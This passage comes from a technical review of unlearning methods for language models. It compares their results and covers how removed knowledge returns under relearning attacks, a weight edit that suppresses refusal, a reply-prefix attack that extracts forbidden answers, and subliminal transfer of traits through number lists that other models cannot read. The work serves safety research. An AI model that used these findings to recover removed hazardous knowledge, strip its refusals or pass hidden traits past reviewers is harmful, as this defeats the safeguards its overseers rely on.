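Suppose the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.8 with no prefix, 0.9 with the expert prefix and 0.1 with the novice prefix. The odds are 4, 9 and 1/9. With η = 1, the target odds are 4 × (1/9) / 9, or about 0.05, which is a probability of 0.047. But if the probability with the novice prefix is also 0.9, the ratio has no effect and the target stays at 0.8. ELM shares this weakness with the reinforced copy, because both find only tokens on which two versions of the model differ.

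The student learns these targets through LoRA matrices in the early layers and matches the original model on a retain set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 32.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 46.7% to 27.2% on its cybersecurity questions. Its general knowledge score fell by two points. On the Harry Potter questions, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 38.3%, far below that of Eldan and Russinovich's student.

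To measure how much the novice's predictions contributed, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the edited targets with random ones. Zephyr-7B still answered 57.9% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 29.7% after normal ELM training. On cybersecurity, however, the content of the targets made little difference, at least to the multiple-choice score. Accuracy fell to 28.7% with random targets and 27.2% with the edited ones.

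### Subtracting a constant from the memorised token

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, avoid the search for suspicious tokens by using the forget text itself. At every position, they subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the text:

z̃ = z − γe

Here e is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The student minimises the cross-entropy to the resulting distribution. The targets come from the frozen original model and never change, so training has a definite end point, which gradient ascent and NPO lack. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on news articles, both methods eventually wrecked the model, while UNDIAL stabilised at every learning rate and γ they tried. UNDIAL has since become a standard baseline. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for comparing unlearning methods, includes it, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation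 Patching* (2026) trained UNDIAL models with γ fixed at 10.

The right size for γ depends on how much probability the model gives the token. A memorised token with a probability of 0.999 has odds of 999 to 1. Subtracting γ = 2 from its logit divides the odds by 7.4, to 135 to 1, which is a probability of 0.993. A student that matched this target perfectly would still recite the text. The gradient on the token's logit is the difference between the two probabilities, only 0.006, so training would barely change the logit anyway.

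The table shows the target for tokens with different starting probabilities in a vocabulary of 32,000. The last two columns give the uniform probability, 1/32,000, and the subtraction that would produce it.

| Original probability | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | Uniform target | Subtraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 0.00003 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 10.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.00003 | 5.8 |

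No single constant suits all three tokens. With γ = 10, the memorised token is still more than a thousand times as likely as a token picked at random, while the token that started at 0.01 becomes almost 70 times less likely than a random one. A model would not give a token such a low probability just because it had never seen the text.

### A uniform target

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the constant. They set the token's probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and work out the logit that produces it. If S is the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all other tokens, the new logit h must satisfy

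exp(h) / (exp(h) + S) = 1 / |V|

which gives

h = ln( S / (|V| − 1) )

The subtraction now varies by token, as the last column of the table shows. The memorised token at 0.999 drops out of the target immediately, whatever its original score.

The other tokens keep their odds relative to each other and share the rest of the probability. If "Ron" had 0.999, the tokens that shared the other 0.001 now share almost everything, so each becomes about a thousand times more likely. The target now depends heavily on the model's second choice, and if that is "Hermione", the target still contains knowledge of the books. Eldan and Russinovich's objection to simple penalties therefore also applies to this edit and to UNDIAL with a large γ.

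The student also learns more slowly at first than the target suggests, because Unilogit uses reverse KL. When two distributions differ only in one token's logit, by an amount γ, and training treats the target as a constant, the gradient on that logit is

p(1 − p)γ

where p is the student's probability for the token. For a memorised token at 0.999 and the uniform target, this is 0.017. Forward KL to the same target would give 0.999. As p falls to 0.5, the reverse-KL gradient rises to 2.6, so the most firmly memorised tokens move slowly at first and then quickly. Vasilev and colleagues nevertheless found that reverse KL forgot considerably more than forward KL when they tuned both to retain the same amount.

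### Fixed and updated targets

Unilogit also differs from UNDIAL in recomputing its targets from the current student at every step. The memorised token's target probability is always 1/|V|, so the reductions don't add up as they would with a fixed subtraction. Only the other tokens' target probabilities change with the student.

Vasilev and colleagues reason that if unlearning works, the student gradually comes to resemble a model trained without the forget set, so its predictions for the other tokens should be a better guide than the original model's. To test this, they measured the KL divergence between the retrained model's predictions and each method's targets on 100 forget-set samples from MUSE's news articles.

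UNDIAL's targets were further from the retrained model than the original model's unedited predictions. Reducing γ brought them closer, but only because the targets then approached the unedited predictions. Unilogit's targets moved towards the retrained model during training and ended much closer to it than the original model was. The trained Unilogit student's predictions were also closer to the retrained model's than those of students trained with NPO or UNDIAL.

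From this, Vasilev and colleagues conclude that targets computed only from the original model cannot get closer to the retrained model than the original already is, except perhaps with a carefully tuned γ that works for every sample. This is too strong as a general claim. If the retrained model gives a token 0.05, the original gives it 0.999, and both give the other tokens the same relative odds, subtracting 9.85 from the token's score reproduces the retrained model's distribution exactly. The more likely problem is that UNDIAL makes the same subtraction at every position, including words such as "of" that any model would predict. The uniform target also pushes these words down, often further, so it is surprising that Unilogit's targets came so close to the retrained model.

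Another experiment gives cleaner evidence for updating the targets. Vasilev and colleagues trained a version of Unilogit with targets from the original model and tuned it to retain as much as the standard version. It forgot more than UNDIAL but less than standard Unilogit, so the uniform target and the updating each seem to help.

The table shows their results on the news articles. All these students also learned to match the original model on a retain set.

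| Model | Recitation | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4 | 41.5 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| Unilogit | 39.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Unilogit has the best balance, but on questions about the forgotten articles it closed only 9 points of the 29-point gap between the original and the retrained model. Its privacy leakage score was −99.75, almost the same as the original model's, so an outsider could still tell that the model had trained on the articles. The target may have dropped the memorised tokens, but the student did not come close to matching it. Raising the learning rate tenfold did not solve the problem for UNDIAL, whose score fell to 18.7 on the forgotten articles, well below the retrained model's, and to 26.5 on the retained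 ones.

eBay, where several of the Unilogit researchers work, could use unlearning to remove a seller's product listings from a model. For a seller with 387 items, Unilogit reduced the overlap between the student's completions of the forgotten descriptions and the real text from 89.3% to 0.2%. Overlap on neighbouring items fell only from 80.8% to 78.2%. With UNDIAL, overlap was 15.1% on the forgotten items and 75.9% on the neighbouring ones. But 0.2% is suspiciously low, because even a wrong guess at a product description should share some common words with the real one. The student was probably no longer writing normal descriptions for that seller.

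### Editing only some positions

Most words in a forget set are not worth forgetting, so Dong and colleagues tried a variant of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and named entities. On small GPT-Neo models, this variant generated more natural text at the same level of forgetting.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, choose the positions by probability and also put the remaining ones to use:

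1. Run the frozen original model over a text from the forget set and record the probability it gives each token that actually comes next.
2. Leave out the opening, such as the question, where probabilities are low only because the model has seen too little context.
3. Mark the half of the positions with the lowest probabilities.
4. At the marked positions, remove the memorised token from the target by setting its logit to minus infinity.
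5. At all other positions, use the original model's distribution as the target.
6. Train the student on every position with forward KL, over the most probable tokens that remain in each target.

Suppose a text contains "She was born in Astana in 1952", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.999 to "was", 0.998 to "in", 0.93 to "Astana" and 0.90 to "1952". The student learns to stop predicting "Astana" and "1952" and to keep predicting "was" and "in". The unmarked positions serve as a retain set, so SHRED doesn't need a separate one. This is useful when a developer has the texts to remove but no suitable collection of similar texts to keep.

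Removing one token may not be enough if the model can express the same fact in other words. SHRED's second version therefore also removes the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. But a memorised token with a probability of 0.999 is the whole nucleus by itself, so the second version removes nothing more than the first at the positions where the memory is strongest.

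The table compares SHRED with the original and retrained models. Hubble is a set of models pretrained on data with known texts inserted. RWKU tests whether a model can forget real, famous people, and has no retrained model. The forgetting score is based on recitation for news and Hubble, answers to questions for books, and a mixture of tests for RWKU. Kept knowledge is scored on questions about the retain set for news and books, and on general ability for Hubble and RWKU.

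| Test | Forgetting: original | SHRED | Retrained | Kept knowledge: original | SHRED | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 58.4 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 55.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Books | 59.4 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 66.9 | 51.9 | 74.5 |
| Hubble, facts | 100.0 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| RWKU | 80.1 | 27.7 | | 63.5 | 56.5 | |

SHRED is one of the few methods that closely match the retrained models' forgetting. Hu and colleagues also report that it offers the best trade-off between forgetting and usefulness on every benchmark, but in their own RWKU results, a cross-entropy method with a retain set beat SHRED on both measures, scoring 26.5 for forgetting and 58.2 for kept knowledge.

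### Whether low-probability positions hold the facts

SHRED assumes that the facts in a text are at the positions where the model is least certain. Hu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes common continuations probable, so grammar and stock phrases get high probabilities, while unusual names and dates get lower ones even after the model has memorised them. They illustrate this with example texts from six kinds of unlearning task, in which the least probable half of the tokens includes the names, dates and technical terms. Hu and colleagues do not count how many facts fall into each half.

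Hu and colleagues' better evidence comes from varying the share of marked positions on TOFU. When they marked 10%, the model forgot little. Marking 50% or 75% gave the best combinations of forgetting and usefulness, and marking every position, which is close to UNDIAL, was worse than either. This shows that leaving some positions unmarked helps. To show that probability is a good way to choose which positions to mark, they would also have needed to try marking a random half, or only the nouns and names as Dong and colleagues did.

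The idea could fail in several ways. The ranking is relative to the rest of the text, so a perfectly memorised name can end up in the upper half if the wording around it is hard to predict, and training then preserves it. A name's second appearance is often easy to predict from its first, as are the later tokens of a long name once the first has appeared, so these can also end up in the upper half. A word can also have a low probability only because another word would have fit, such as "writer" for "author", and lowering that probability removes no fact.

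One published answer may show such a failure. When Hu and colleagues asked about a fictitious author born on 9 June 1951, the SHRED student answered 25 March 1951, while the retrained model guessed 12 August 1971. They count the student's answer as forgotten, but its year is correct. With only one answer, the match could be chance. Scoring the day, month and year separately would settle whether it is.

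SHRED also can't remove knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points at settings that preserved general knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that only 46% of the correct answers shared a keyword with the forget set, compared with 93% in biology. They inspected five of the cybersecurity matches and judged four to be coincidences, such as "address" in two unrelated senses. They estimate that the model could have learned 10% to 15% of the answers from the forget set, but five matches are a small sample. Methods that disturb a whole subject do better on this test because they also remove knowledge that the model acquired elsewhere.

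### Teachers that are told to forget

A prompt can also produce the edited scores. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) instructs the teacher to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student receives only the question and learns to refuse as the teacher does. This is context distillation, except that the student trains only on the first token of the answer and matches the teacher's raw logits only for the teacher's most probable tokens. The training set for Harry Potter consisted of 100 questions about the books and 100 unrelated ones, with no passages from the books and no written refusals.

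A student trained to match only the raw logits of the teacher's top tokens can still favor a different token. Suppose the teacher's top tokens are "None", with a logit of 20, and "Unfortunately", with 18. A student that matches both logits has zero loss even if it still gives "Ron" a logit of 25, because the loss doesn't include "Ron". Matching full probability distributions would prevent this.

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, close the gap by also comparing the two models on the student's top tokens:

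loss = Σ d(student, teacher) over the teacher's top tokens + α · Σ d(student, teacher) over the student's top tokens

where d measures the distance between two logits. The first sum raises the refusals, and the second lowers "Ron". They also rewrote all the training data as questions and answers, added questions about neighbouring subjects, and gave the teacher a separate prompt for each purpose.

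The table shows their results for Harry Potter. "Neighbouring" is accuracy on related subjects that the model should still know, such as *Fantastic Beasts*. "Attack" is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a forbidden answer by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here are the details".

| Model | Forgotten answers | General answers | Neighbouring | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
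| Original | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| Teacher with all prompts combined | 6.2 | 60.9 | 26.8 | 13.5 |
| DUET, trained on that teacher | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 |
| Bidirectional method | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 |
| Bidirectional data, DUET's loss | 3.2 | 74.0 | 57.6 | 12.5 |

The last row shows that the second sum contributed little. Most of the improvement over DUET came from the data and the separate prompts. The DUET student had the same low accuracy as its teacher on neighbouring subjects, but its general knowledge score fell from 60.8 to 49.9, while the teacher's stayed at 60.3.

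### Fluency

Lowering the score of the right word at every position makes a model forget, but it can also make all of the model's writing less natural. The clearest evidence comes from UNDIAL's experiments on GPT-Neo with 125 million weights. Dong and colleagues made the model forget passages it could recite from its pretraining data, then had it continue unrelated Wikipedia passages.

In the table, extraction measures how much of the model's output matches the memorised text. Naturalness is the MAUVE score, which compares generated text with human writing, and higher is better. The last column is the average score on six multiple-choice tests.

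| Training | Extraction | Naturalness | Perplexity | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 50.3 |
| NPO, weaker | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 51.5 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 42.1 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 49.9 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 49.8 |

At γ = 10, UNDIAL's perplexity on unrelated text nearly quadrupled, but its multiple-choice average dropped by less than half a point, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the damage. The damage was still much milder than the collapse under stronger NPO. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed little, probably because the memorised tokens had already lost nearly all their probability in the target.

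UNDIAL treats function words the same way as other words. In a memorised text, the model also predicts these words with near certainty, so the edit teaches the student to avoid them even where no other word makes sense. SHRED should prevent much of this because it leaves some positions unmarked. Its answers on TOFU after unlearning are normal sentences, but Hu and colleagues did not run the Wikipedia test.

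ELM's side effect appears mainly when someone asks about the forgotten subject. Gandikota and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of Zephyr-7B's answers to WMDP questions. The perplexity was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. When ELM was run without its extra training term, which uses text written from the edited distribution, the answers were gibberish, with a perplexity of 29.8. ELM computes its main targets on existing texts, so without the extra term the student isn't trained to continue its own altered answers. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B stayed fluent without the term. Fluent answers can still be nonsensical, as when the ELM student was asked a technical question about two families of viruses and replied that one was "alpha dominant" and that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue.

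### Related facts

As with flattened attention, TOFU's overall score hides a loss of related knowledge. After SHRED, the probability of correct answers about retained authors was 0.74, compared with 0.99 in the retrained model. But the overall utility score was higher (0.66 against 0.61) because the student had improved on real authors (from 0.07 to 0.25) and world facts (from 0.02 to 0.11). Hu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on fictitious authors had suppressed the model's older knowledge, and unlearning brought some of it back. For example, the student could again say that Khushwant Singh wrote *Train to Pakistan*.

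RWKU asks about the famous people to be forgotten and about neighbouring facts. Vasilev and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on it without a retain set:

| Training | Forget set | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 77.5 | 43.2 |
| UNDIAL, lower learning rate | 56.9 | 73.2 | 41.9 |
| UNDIAL, higher learning rate | 57.2 | 65.5 | 41.0 |
| NPO | 19.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Unilogit, lower learning rate | 20.4 | 65.7 | 41.9 |
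| Unilogit, higher learning rate | 5.8 | 43.2 | 28.1 |

UNDIAL stopped forgetting at about 57, and further training only damaged neighbouring facts. A weak target could explain this. One UNDIAL run used γ = 5, which lowers a token's probability only from 0.999 to 0.87, so the student could match the target and still know the fact. Unilogit forgot far more than UNDIAL, and it kept more of the neighbouring facts than NPO did at a similar level of forgetting. But a learning rate only two and a half times higher lowered Unilogit's score on neighbouring facts by another 22 points and its reasoning score by a third. Without a retain set, nothing ties an updated target to the original model. If a training step distorts the probabilities of the other tokens, the next target contains the distortion, and matching that target doesn't correct it.

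SHRED's fixed targets keep the student from drifting far. On TOFU, the student's utility stayed within 0.02 of its final level for tens of thousands of extra steps, while the version that marked every position drifted further. When the removal requests grew in three rounds from 1% to 10% of the authors in the dataset, utility fell by 0.08 with SHRED and by about 0.15 with NPO and RMU.

How the developer updates the weights also affects related facts, but the evidence conflicts on which method is better. Gandikota and colleagues found that LoRA in the early layers removed a subject more precisely than ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that SHRED's utility ended about eight points lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They put the LoRA matrices in every layer and had no retain set, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

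They also found that updating on one or two texts at a time preserved more utility than updating on 20 or 40. Their explanation is that averaging over many texts mainly changes what the texts have in common, such as how a biography is written, which the model also needs for other people's biographies.

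## Whether the trained-in change lasts

A model that no longer answers questions about Harry Potter may still have the facts in its weights, while another part of the network keeps them out of the output. This matters most after a developer releases the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Researchers look for hidden knowledge with a *relearning test*. They fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on related data and measure how fast the knowledge returns.

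### What a relearning test measures

Fine-tuning also teaches a model new things, so a model that answers correctly afterwards did not necessarily have the knowledge before. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that cannot be guessed from them. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the recovered facts, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The results also suggest that when researchers first fine-tune a model on the facts it will have to forget, as they do in TOFU, unlearning looks more robust than it is.

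Another solution is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their SHRED student for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions, and did the same with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The retrained model can only have learned from the 40 examples, so a larger gain in the student would suggest leftover knowledge.

The test must also be strong enough to recover something. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one common optimiser recovered nothing from any model, and another ruined every model's general abilities. Neither result shows that an unlearning method is robust.

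Sometimes a model can recover unlearned information with very little help. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers asked unlearned models for the name of a TOFU author and supplied the start of the answer, up to the word "is". The models gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time, more often than without this help. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the name largely intact.

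### Imitating a model that never knew

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a perfect teacher would solve the problem. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle is what an unlearning method for Korean would ideally produce. They also trained a similar pair with 300 million weights on arithmetic, where the reference model learned all four operations and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

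Two students then learned to match the oracle's predictions under forward KL, on English and Korean text. One started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and kept the best result for the attacker at each step. The student that started as the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle, although half of its training text was in Korean. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

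This is a problem for unlearning with an altered self-teacher, because the student normally starts as a copy of the model that has the knowledge. A better target, such as Unilogit's, can bring the student's predictions closer to those of a retrained model, but the student would still relearn the knowledge faster than that model, even if their predictions matched perfectly.

### Why the starting weights matter

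Training on a teacher's outputs changes the student only until the outputs match. Suppose a piece of knowledge depends on two weights, a store s and a gate g, and the model's output is their product. The original model has s = 10 and g = 1, so its output is 10. The teacher's output is 0, and the student minimises

½(gs)²

The gradient is gs² = 100 on the gate and g²s = 10 on the store, so the gate closes while the store is still almost full. With small training steps, the student ends at g = 0 and s = 9.95, where it matches the teacher exactly and the gradient is zero.

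If an attacker trains this student to output 10 again, the first gradient on the gate has a size of 99.5, compared with 1 in a student that started with g = 0 and a small random store of 0.1. Both students gave the same output before the attack, but the first begins to relearn about a hundred times faster. Real networks are far more complicated, and Lee and colleagues did not locate the surviving knowledge.

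### Distilling into a fresh model

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with unlearned versions of the reference model. They made these with maximum entropy, RMU, and a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They then used the original pretraining text to distill each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student.

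The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. That teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, while the maximum-entropy teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

Unlearning followed by distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering, which is its main advantage. To filter a corpus, a developer must decide whether to keep each document. Here the developer labels less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, enough for the unlearning step, and distils on unlabelled text. But the student model still has to learn everything from scratch.

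### UNDO

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues start the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all of the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's predictions under forward KL.

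With θ for the teacher's weights and N for random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. In most of the experiments β was 0.1, so the damage mostly shrinks the weights. For example, with α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 mixed with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212.

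Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. They trained each student until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task or had gone through the pretraining data once. They scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned teacher and 1 is a model retrained on filtered data. More damage made the student more robust but also took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the training required, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness didn't improve meaningfully until α reached about 0.55. The value of β mattered much less.

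At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. Including it adds roughly a third to each distillation step, so the real saving is smaller.

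After both 40 and 500 steps of relearning, UNDO offered better combinations of kept and forgotten abilities than UNDIAL, which doesn't damage the student's weights, and two methods designed to resist relearning.

### A larger model

The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues trained the model to unlearn the WMDP biology or cybersecurity material, then repaired the damaged copy on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in the original training. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in every case, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about five points. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge.

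Because Lee and colleagues had so little text for the repair, they could use only mild damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, and the distilled students scored 49% with α = 0.25 and 37% with α = 0.35. With α = 0.6, the value that had worked well in the small models, the student scored 25%, no better than guessing. They expect that a company with the original data and more compute could repair heavier damage, but they lacked the resources to test this.

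### Does slow relearning mean the knowledge is gone?

In the example with a store and a gate, suppose someone multiplies the fresh student's store by 100. Its gate is closed, so the output is still 0, but the student now relearns as fast as the one that kept its knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that transformers can also be rescaled in ways that change how fast they relearn without changing any output. They applied this to two published models with 6.9 billion weights, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered model had relearned more slowly, but rescaling could remove or even reverse that advantage.

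So a difference in relearning speed does not by itself show how much knowledge remains. UNDO may be particularly open to this objection, since it begins by shrinking the weights. Trying ten learning rates, as Lee and colleagues did, can compensate for some changes of scale, but not for one that enlarges some weights and shrinks others. Deeb and Roger's test gives better evidence of hidden knowledge, because it recovers facts that the attacker did not supply. But a failure to recover the facts does not show that they are gone, since the attack could have been too weak.

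A model can also relearn more slowly than one trained on filtered data alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on a corpus without its most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on the whole corpus. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning this took.

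| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took 20 times as much text with gradient ascent during pretraining as with filtering alone, while RMU after pretraining hardly helped. A model can therefore resist relearning better than one retrained on filtered data, which is Lee and colleagues' standard of comparison. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether their model has less leftover medical knowledge or is just slower to learn the subject. In the smallest model, they also tried distillation towards Unilogit's uniform target and towards an early version of the model itself, but gradient ascent gave a better trade-off with general performance.

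The change did not last long in any of these models. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, so an attacker with a modest collection of medical articles could undo it.

There is also some evidence that unlearning can last without damaged or random starting weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that occurred after the loss on the retain set had risen by more than 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. This suggests stopping unlearning as soon as it starts to harm other abilities, though the runs tested only one type of attack. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the best unlearning methods as consistently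 vulnerable to dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

### Steering written into the weights

Most people who fine-tune a model have no wish to undo its earlier training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied what such ordinary training does to a steering edit. They wrote the edit directly into the weights, without distillation. If d is a steering direction of length one and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

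W′ = W − a · ddᵀW

With a = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along d. With a between 0 and 1, it writes less along d, and with a plus sign in the formula it writes more. This works because the change is proportional to what the matrix already writes. The fixed vector that ACSD's teacher adds cannot be built into these matrices in the same way.

Glass and colleagues made two edits to each of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One suppressed refusal, and the other made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways:

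- Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, for 1,024 steps. About 0.1% of the answers were refusals.
- Reinforcement learning used about 420 steps on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate model scored the answers and gave harmful ones low scores.

The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

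| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning reversed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning reversed only 2%. This does not establish that reinforcement learning generally reverses less of an edit, because the data differed and reinforcement learning used a learning rate ten times lower.

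The edit for shorter answers lasted better. It cut the average answer from 108 to 61 tokens, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. But the models varied widely. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models' answers stayed short, while SOLAR's grew from 72 tokens back to 128, about their original length. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data, which contained refusals but little that specifically encouraged long answers. They did not test this directly by varying the share of refusals.

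One might expect that fine-tuning had simply undone the edit. To check, they compared the edit E with the later change U in the same matrices:

share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. The share is 1 if training cancels the edit and 0 if it leaves it in place. It averaged 0.0009 over the 20 runs and never exceeded 0.008, even in runs where refusal had fully returned. Training changed the weights along d nearly three times as much as along a random direction, but mostly not in the way that would restore the original pattern.

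The models therefore seem to have learned another way to refuse after the edit blocked the first. They had already learned to refuse before the edit, and roughly 260 refusals among the training examples were apparently enough to restore the behaviour. Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route or check whether steering along d again would block it. They measured only the matrices that contain the edit, so the change could lie elsewhere in the network. A developer who finds the edit intact in the weights would still have to test the behaviour again to know whether the edit works.

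The change might last better or worse in a student trained towards a steered teacher than in these edited models. The closest evidence comes from safety training with a different kind of teacher. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher whose pretraining data included refusals and safer versions of harmful web pages. The student, an ordinary pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights, wrote answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities. After later fine-tuning on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5.0 percentage points in the student, compared with 11.6 in a model that had received only conventional safety training. Safer behaviour can therefore be made more durable without repeating pretraining, although some of it still wore off.

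## How traits pass through unrelated text

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can relearn unwanted knowledge quickly. It is also more prone to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated text.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described and named the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they told a copy of a language model in a system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the prompt, and it came to prefer owls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different owl-loving teacher model, which continued 192, 437, 362, 144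 and 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when its preference came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. The number lists do not seem to contain a readable message. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that other language models could not find the animal in them, and neither could a model with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the signal.

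Traits transfer mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats, had it write numbers, and trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on those numbers. The table shows how often, in percent, each model named the cat as its favourite animal.

| Student's size (billions of weights) | Before training | After training |
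|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 7 (same weights as the teacher) | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

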